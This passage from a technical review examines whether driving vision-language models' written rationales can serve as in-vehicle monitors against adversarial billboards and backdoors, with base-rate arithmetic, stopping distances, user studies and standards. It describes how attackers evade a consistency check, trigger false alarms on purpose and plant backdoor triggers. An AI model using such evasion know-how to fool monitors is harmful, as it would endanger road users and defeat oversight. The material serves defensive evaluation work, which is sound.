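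A second driving VLM might still help detect an attack. Patches made for another model failed to produce the intended output in 21 to 35 per cent of frames. If the first model was giving dangerous advice during some of those frames, the two models would have disagreed, and a monitor could have noticed. But two models can also disagree without an attack, and the study did not measure how often they do.

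Lidar provides a more independent check because a printed pattern does not change the distance to the lorry, so the laser pulses would still show an obstacle in the lane. However, lidar cannot show whether a traffic light is red. A stored map is also independent of the camera, but it cannot include a lorry that stopped five minutes ago. A second camera would capture the same billboard, though it might help against an attack on the first camera's sensor or cable.

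Even a fully independent check of the rationale does not help when the text is right and the action is wrong. Trinh, Akhtar and Azam (2026), in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword*, tested a consistency check on DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model that writes a plan before it acts. The check compared the plan with the robot's instruction, which the attacker could not change. The check's AUC was 0.996 when the attacker replaced the object named in the plan, but it fell to 0.493, no better than guessing, when the attacker took the check into account.

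Attacks on the camera image caused the robot to fail without producing a clear alarm. One such attack, with the common bound of 8/255, reduced the robot's success rate from 93 to 56 per cent, yet the check detected it with an AUC of only 0.551. Trinh and colleagues attribute the low AUC to the plan and the action changing together, since both depend on the same disturbed image. The check compared the plan only with the instruction, not with the action, which may be a simpler explanation. The average agreement between plan and instruction hardly moved from its normal value of 0.867, so the robot seems mostly to have written the right plan and then failed to carry it out.

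### Comparing the present with earlier frames

The history check needs no second sensor, but it works only if the lorry appeared in the model's log before the patch took effect. If the billboard comes into view first, the lorry never appears in the log, so there is no contradiction to detect.

*Drive the Thoughts* cites some evidence that a change in the rationale can serve as a warning. Priyadershi and Frtunikj disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo-R1 and found that the trajectory deviated 5.3 times more when the rationale changed. This seems to conflict with ReasonBreak, which found only a weak correlation between changes in the rationale and changes in the trajectory. The type of attack may explain the difference, since ReasonBreak garbled the instruction and left the images unchanged.

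A car has no clean copy of a disturbed image to compare it with. It has only earlier frames, and the rationale should change between frames as the road changes. The Alpamayo models also write only one sentence, usually with one cause. If that sentence switches from the lorry to a red light, the model may still be detecting the lorry. A check against earlier rationales would raise many false alarms if it treated every omitted object as a disappearance. It would work better with a model that listed all the important objects in every frame.

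Smoothing the output over time could make matters worse. Fernandez and colleagues note that many driving systems assume perception errors are brief and can be filtered out. Their patches worked in most frames, so a filter that followed the majority of recent frames would often have kept the false descriptions and discarded the few correct ones as noise.

### Whether the rationale is still needed

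Once a car has an independent account of the scene, its software can check the planned path against it directly. If lidar detects a stationary object in the lane and the path runs through it, the path is wrong regardless of the text. This comparison would catch the attack both when the model's text describes a clear lane and when it mentions the lorry but the car drives on. All three checks in the table miss a car that brakes too gently, but this comparison would catch it too, because software can calculate that the car would still be moving when it reached the lorry.

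*Drive the Thoughts* compares its consistency monitors with two monitors that do not read the text. One, a two-second rule, raises an alarm if another road user is inside the area the car could reach within two seconds. It flagged 4 of the 9 unsafe paths and 33 of the 91 safe ones. The consistency monitor that used Claude Opus 5.5 and lane position flagged 7 of the unsafe paths and 18 of the safe ones. On a separate set of 15 unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the two-second rule flagged 4, and the consistency monitors with lane position flagged between 7 and 10, depending on the language model.

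These results suggest that the rationale helps, but the comparison favours the consistency monitors because they received lane positions from a detailed map and the two-second rule did not. One of the unsafe paths turned left into the kerb, which a program with the map could have detected without the rationale. A fair test would give two monitors the same map and object positions and let only one read the rationale.

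The rationale seems more useful where the shape of the path reveals little. A path straight across a junction looks the same whether the light is green or red, so a rationale that mentions a green light gives a monitor a specific claim to check. But a second model that can check this claim can also detect the light's colour without the rationale, and the monitor can compare that colour with the path. The rationale then mainly helps the monitor select what to check.

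Only the driving model can provide evidence about its own error. If its rationale described a clear lane, an engineer would first investigate how the model perceived the lorry. If the rationale mentioned the lorry and the model drove on, the fault more likely lies between the rationale and the path. This diagnosis depends on a connection between the two, and studies of Alpamayo-1.5 disagree about how strong that connection is. Chembu and colleagues call the rationale "functionally decorative" because replacing it did not visibly change the path. According to *Drive the Thoughts*, *VLADriveBench* (2026) concludes that the reasoning influences Alpamayo-1.5's actions but not ORION's.

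The *VLADriveBench* result deserves more weight on this point. *VLADriveBench* confirmed that reinserting Alpamayo's own text left the model's stored internal state and its path exactly the same, so the insertion method itself was not changing the result. An engineer could therefore treat Alpamayo-1.5's rationale as a lead worth investigating, while the same kind of sentence from ORION would be a much weaker clue to why the car drove on.

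## Using explanations as a safety monitor in the vehicle

A monitor in a moving car has to detect rare attacks among a very large number of ordinary frames, and a person or system has to act on the alarm before the car reaches the hazard. Whether this is possible depends on how common attacks are, how many alarms the monitor raises per hour of driving, and how far the car travels before the response. Laboratory tests seldom report any of these figures.

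### How many alarms would be real

With r for the detector's recall, f for its false alarm rate and p for the share of frames that contain an attack, the earlier formula for precision becomes

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

PIP had a recall of 95 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1 per cent on photographs like those it was trained on. If a detector in a car did as well and one frame in 100,000 contained an attack, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. In ten million frames, the detector would flag 95 of the 100 attacked ones and 99,999 of the 9,999,900 clean ones. If it checked two frames a second, it would raise 72 false alarms an hour, or one every 50 seconds.

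The attack frequency is invented and probably too high. A billboard that stays in view for 3.4 seconds appears in about seven frames, so if one frame in 100,000 is attacked, there is one attack every 97 hours of driving. Someone who drives for an hour a day would see an adversarial billboard about every three months.

Better recall would hardly help, because even a detector that caught every attacked frame would be wrong in 999 of every 1,000 alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 clean frames, or one false alarm in nearly 15 hours.

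Confirming such a low false alarm rate takes a long test. If a detector raises no false alarms on n independent clean frames, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a rate of one in 105,000 would therefore take about 316,000 such frames with no false alarms. Sahu and colleagues recorded no false alarms for their camera-based detector AD², but they tested only 1,780 clean samples. That result is compatible with a rate of up to 0.17 per cent, or 12 false alarms an hour at two frames a second. The samples also came from one simulated route and were a second apart, so they cover at most half an hour of driving.

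Checking for contradictions between the rationale and the trajectory would be a much worse starting point for a monitor, because simple versions of that check raised alarms in 7 to 54 per cent of unattacked scenes.

### Waiting for several flagged frames

An obvious remedy is to raise an alarm only after three flagged frames in a row. If errors in successive frames were independent, the chance of three false flags in a row would be one in a million (0.01³), and the car would raise a false alarm about once in 140 hours. The rule would also catch more than 99 per cent of attacks, because seven attacked frames contain several possible runs of three. At one attack every 97 hours, nearly 60 per cent of alarms would be real.

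Errors in successive frames are not independent, though. At 85 km/h, a car moves 12 metres in half a second, so the next frame shows much the same road in the same light. If an unusual but harmless billboard caused the first false flag, it will probably cause the next one too. Suppose a false flag has an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another. The 72 false flags an hour would then come in about 14 runs averaging five frames each, and 64 per cent of those runs would last at least three frames. The car would raise about nine false alarms an hour, and only one alarm in 900 would be real. A repeat chance of 50 per cent would give almost the same number of false alarms.

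A detector's misses can repeat across frames. If it misses 5 per cent of attacked frames because it fails on 5 per cent of patches, looking at more frames of the same patch won't help. A developer therefore has to measure how errors cluster on real drives, because single-frame error rates and tests on unrelated photographs don't show this.

The rule also assumes that the attack is present in every frame, but Sahu and colleagues found that attacking only some frames could still cause serious driving failures. This is a reason to count flags over a longer period as well as in unbroken runs.

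### The distance covered during a check

The table shows how far a car travels during each delay at 85 km/h, or 23.6 metres per second. The 99-millisecond delay in the second row is NVIDIA's road-test figure for Alpamayo-R1.

| What the car waits for | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| AD² to check one sample | 0.16 ms | 4 mm |
| One extra pass through the driving model | up to 99 ms | 2.3 m |
| A second flagged frame, at two frames a second | 0.5 s | 12 m |
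| A third flagged frame | 1 s | 24 m |
| A SmoothGrad map from 10 to 50 noisy copies, one after another | about 1 to 5 s | 23 to 117 m |
| A driver to take over with 7 seconds' warning | 7 s | 165 m |

PIP belongs in the second row. It needs one extra run of the model, in which only the first word of the answer matters, so it should take less time than producing a full rationale and trajectory. Zhang and colleagues consider the single extra run an advantage, since large models require a lot of computation and a detector that needed many extra runs would be impractical. But a car that ran PIP and the driving model in turn on one processor could not plan as often. Running PIP on a second processor would not delay the plan, but would require more hardware.

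Longer rationales also add delay. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that the delay in Alpamayo 1 rose linearly with the number of tokens in its rationale, and that garbled instructions could sometimes double the rationale's length. Even if that doubled the entire 99-millisecond delay, the car would travel only another 2.3 metres. Asking a model for a more detailed explanation, so that a monitor has more to check, would add a similar delay for each extra sentence.

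Waiting for more frames to confirm a warning takes longer than the computation. In the lorry example, the car is 80 metres from the lorry when the patch comes into view, and it needs 70 metres to stop when braking at 4 metres per second squared. That leaves the monitor 0.4 seconds, less than the gap between two frames. With emergency braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car would stop in about 35 metres, leaving the monitor 1.9 seconds. A rule that requires three flagged frames could take up to 1.5 seconds plus processing time, which would just fit within the 1.9 seconds.

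Checking ten frames a second instead of two would shorten the wait for a third frame to 0.2 seconds. But the car would then check 36,000 frames an hour, and a detector with a 1 per cent false alarm rate would wrongly flag 360 of them. Consecutive frames would also be even more alike.

### What the car should do on an alarm

The right response depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. Let π be that probability, B the harm that the response prevents if there is an attack, and C the harm it causes if there is none. Responding is worthwhile if

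πB > (1 − π)C

When one alarm in a thousand is real, B has to be about a thousand times C. Lifting off the accelerator for two seconds might meet that condition, since a collision at motorway speed is much worse than a small delay. Stopping in a motorway lane almost certainly would not, because the car would become an obstacle like the lorry. At 72 alarms an hour, even the gentle response would slow the car every 50 seconds.

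Interfuser, a driving system tested by Sahu and colleagues, gives some idea of how caution can impair driving. It has a safety controller that limits the model's actions, and it lost less of its driving score under attack than Transfuser, which has no such controller. But with no attack, Interfuser drove slowly, made unnecessary stops and ran out of time after completing 74 per cent of its route.

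The car's response also has to be safe while the attack continues. Sahu and colleagues suggest that a car could switch to a backup controller with prepared actions, such as parking safely, but they leave this to future work. If the backup controller relied on the same cameras, the billboard might mislead it too.

A more promising response to an alarm would be to change how the car treats its other sensors. Radar, for example, returns many weak echoes from bridges and road signs, and a car that braked for all of them would be unusable. For a few seconds after an alarm, the car could brake for weaker echoes than usual. A false alarm would have no effect on most roads, because there would be nothing ahead to brake for. This helps only when the other sensors' readings are ambiguous, since a car whose lidar clearly detects a lorry should brake with or without an alarm.

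An attacker could also set off the alarm on purpose. This is easier than controlling the trajectory, because any pattern that triggers the monitor will do, whether or not it affects the driving model. If every alarm led to an emergency stop, one poster could make every passing car with that monitor brake hard. Drivers behind would have no visible reason to expect the stop, as they would with a traffic cone in the lane. A developer therefore has to choose a response that would be acceptable even if every alarm at a particular spot were false.

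### Whether people find faults from explanations

If software cannot determine what an alarm means, a person might be able to. Most experiments on this have used image classifiers, and participants often failed to find faults they had not been told to look for.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to rely on a signal unrelated to the task, such as a hospital's tag on an X-ray. Such a model resembles one with a backdoor, since adding the signal to another image usually changed the model's label. In their user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some received a warning about possible irrelevant signals.

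Without the warning, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 when people saw only its predictions. It was 3 when they also saw a SmoothGrad map, a ranking of influential training images, or TCAV, which measures how much the model relies on a user-defined concept. No group clearly rejected the model. The ranking of training images also lowered the rating of a sound model from 4 to 3, so part of its effect was general doubt. With the warning, only the TCAV group rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2.

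Gradient-based maps also often highlighted the irrelevant signal in models that did not rely on it. Their similarity to the map expected from a faulty model ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. Similarly, an engineer might blame a highlighted billboard for a decision it had not influenced.

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps and found that the maps sometimes helped people, but often had no effect and sometimes left them doing worse. When people had to judge the model, for instance by predicting whether its answer was right, the maps helped mostly when the model was wrong. This is somewhat encouraging, because those are the cases a safety monitor needs to catch. But the review covered only still images, and Müller notes that the maps often raised people's trust in a model without improving the decisions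 they made with its help.

In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), faulty explanations did not significantly reduce people's trust in a model's predictions. Participants rated even random explanations 4.71 out of 7 for being reasonable and easy to understand, compared with 5.37 for good ones.

People do better with contradictory text. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people one scene each, with a VLM's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was morally acceptable. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and inserted a single type of error into the rest, then asked each person whether the reasoning they saw contained a factual or logical error.

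| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No error inserted | 15.5% |
| A step or detail left out | 39.4% |
| A contradiction | 69.0% |
| An invented detail | 66.3% |

As detectors, these readers had a false alarm rate of 15.5 per cent. An error report from one of them would multiply the odds of a contradiction by 4.5 and the odds of an omission by only 2.5. Readers missed omissions most often. The patched models at the crosswalk often failed to mention the pedestrian, and a rationale that leaves out the lorry would be the same type of error. Park and colleagues also found that confident wording, such as "clearly" or "without doubt", reduced the odds that a reader would report an error by about 40 per cent.

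Moral scenes are a hard test because readers can disagree about the right answer, whereas a passenger can look through the windscreen and see whether there is a lorry. But the participants also had an advantage over a passenger, since they had no car to watch and could take their time.

### Passengers and wrong explanations

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested driving explanations on 232 people. Each participant watched every simulated drive three times, with a different explanation each time. The drives lasted 10 to 30 seconds, and the car always drove correctly. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the accurate explanation gave that reason, and the other two were that it was braking for a cyclist and that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

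| Explanation | Confidence in the car's driving, out of 10 | Would rely on the car in that situation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 5.16 | 36.5% |
| Right action, wrong reason | 3.68 | 24.3% |
| Wrong action and wrong reason | 2.84 | 16.0% |

Passengers evidently notice when an explanation does not fit the road, at least if they are asked to rate it and have seen other versions of the same drive. But the driving was identical in all three versions, so their lower confidence in the driving was a false alarm. With a model such as Alpamayo-1.5, whose rationales often contain mistakes in normal driving, passengers might want to take over from a car that is driving well. Kaufman and colleagues did not test the opposite case, in which the explanation is plausible but the driving is wrong, and a passenger would have to detect the attack.

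Vague explanations can hide errors from passengers. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya et al., 2024) compared vague spoken explanations with specific ones, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane," in a driving simulator with 39 participants. Passengers felt more anxious when specific explanations revealed many mistakes by the car's perception system than when they revealed few. They also felt a stronger urge to take control when specific explanations revealed many mistakes than when vague ones concealed them. The simulator's controls did not work, so the study does not show whether passengers would have intervened at the right moments. Some mistakes might also have been harmless, such as calling a van a bus, and anxiety about those would not make anyone safer.

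Timing also limits how well passengers can use explanations to monitor the vehicle. All participants in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) wanted the explanation before the manoeuvre rather than after it. Models that generate the rationale before the trajectory can in principle provide an early explanation, but only a fraction of a second before the manoeuvre.

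In *UniDrive* (2026), 25 drivers compared explanations from different models and judged those from the new system more trustworthy 82 per cent of the time. The study did not ask them to find an error, so their preference is not evidence that people can find faults.

### Before release and after an incident

Time and false alarms matter much less when the car is not moving. Before release, a developer can run the same scene hundreds of times, and a false alarm does not cause sudden braking on a motorway. After a crash, an investigator only needs to examine a few seconds of driving that are already under suspicion.

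That suspicion raises the base rate, p. Suppose one in a hundred of the crashes that investigators examine involved tampering. A detector with 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false alarm rate would then be right in 49 per cent of its alarms, compared with 0.1 per cent for the same detector on the road.

A tester who looks for a backdoor before release usually has no image that contains the trigger, and a saliency map of an ordinary image cannot reveal the trigger. *Rethinking interpretation* (2023) instead computes maps that do not depend on a particular image and show the patterns a model associates with a label. One of the paper's three classifiers with planted backdoors labeled any picture with a Nike logo a castle, and traces of the logo appeared in the map for "castle". The paper tests the method only on visible triggers and on classifiers with fixed labels. A planned path has no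 such label, so a tester would first have to choose an outcome to investigate, such as a sharp swerve.

Many attribution maps fail to identify a trigger even when the investigator has an image that contains it. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tested attribution methods on 100 images that contained a trigger patch. Several highlighted the patch slightly better on average than a simple edge detector, but only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and measures the change in output, beat it consistently. This supports the plan to erase the billboard from the recording and rerun the driving model. Occlusion can miss very small or very large features and groups of features that act together, so an investigator should also try erasing several objects at once.

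To repeat the drive, the investigator needs the original camera images, motion history, text instruction and exact version of the model. The rationale and trajectory alone would not be enough. Alpamayo's paths are partly random, so the log should also include the random seed.

As a middle option between live monitoring and crash investigation, a manufacturer could collect alarms from many cars without letting them affect the driving. Repeated false alarms make a live monitor unreliable, but they would be easier to handle here. If a harmless billboard sets off the monitor in every passing car, the alarms all come from the same place, and an engineer has to check it only once. An adversarial poster would still fool the first cars to pass, but an engineer might find it before it affected many others.

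### What rules and standards require

UN Regulation No. 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires manufacturers to detect and prevent cyberattacks on their vehicles, monitor for new ones and provide data for forensic analysis. It allows them to use explanations for this but does not require it. Explanations generated offline best fit the forensic requirement. An attack using a printed billboard is also an awkward case for cybersecurity rules, because the attacker never touches the car's electronics.

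UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car generally waits at least ten seconds before it begins a controlled stop, though it may begin immediately after a severe failure. At 85 km/h, a car covers 236 metres in ten seconds, so a takeover request is too slow to protect against a billboard 80 metres away. The regulation also requires the car to record events such as takeover requests and emergency manoeuvres, but not a written rationale.

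ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate for the situation. It excludes cybersecurity threats, which ISO/SAE 21434 covers. A monitor that braked for a harmless billboard would fall under ISO 21448, while the attack it was meant to detect would fall under ISO/SAE 21434. A developer has to satisfy both, and a more sensitive monitor may make ISO/SAE 21434 easier to meet but ISO 21448 harder. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, developers are also expected to support their safety claims with evidence, including any claim that a car is safer because it produces explanations.

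### The evidence a developer would need

Before relying on such a monitor, a developer would have to measure its false alarms per hour of driving in all the weather and places where the car will operate. By the 3/n rule, a claim of fewer than one false alarm per 100 hours requires about 300 hours of driving without a false alarm. None of the detector studies described here reports such a rate.

The developer should measure recall per attack rather than per frame, and only for attacks that change the trajectory. The tests should include printed patches, backdoors and attackers who know about the monitor, all on the driving model that the car will use. For each attack, the developer should record how far the car was from the hazard when the alarm came, because an alarm 20 metres before a lorry can count as a detection in the results but come too late to prevent a crash.

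The vehicle's response to an alarm needs its own closed-loop tests, with and without attacks, to count the collisions it prevents and causes. Some tests should include objects that trigger the alarm without affecting the driving model.

The developer should then repeat everything with a monitor that has the same information except the explanation, to see whether the explanation adds anything. If people are part of the response, they should be tested the same way. One group should see the explanation and another only the road and a plain warning, and the developer should measure whether people in each group intervene when the plan is dangerous and leave the car alone when it isn't.
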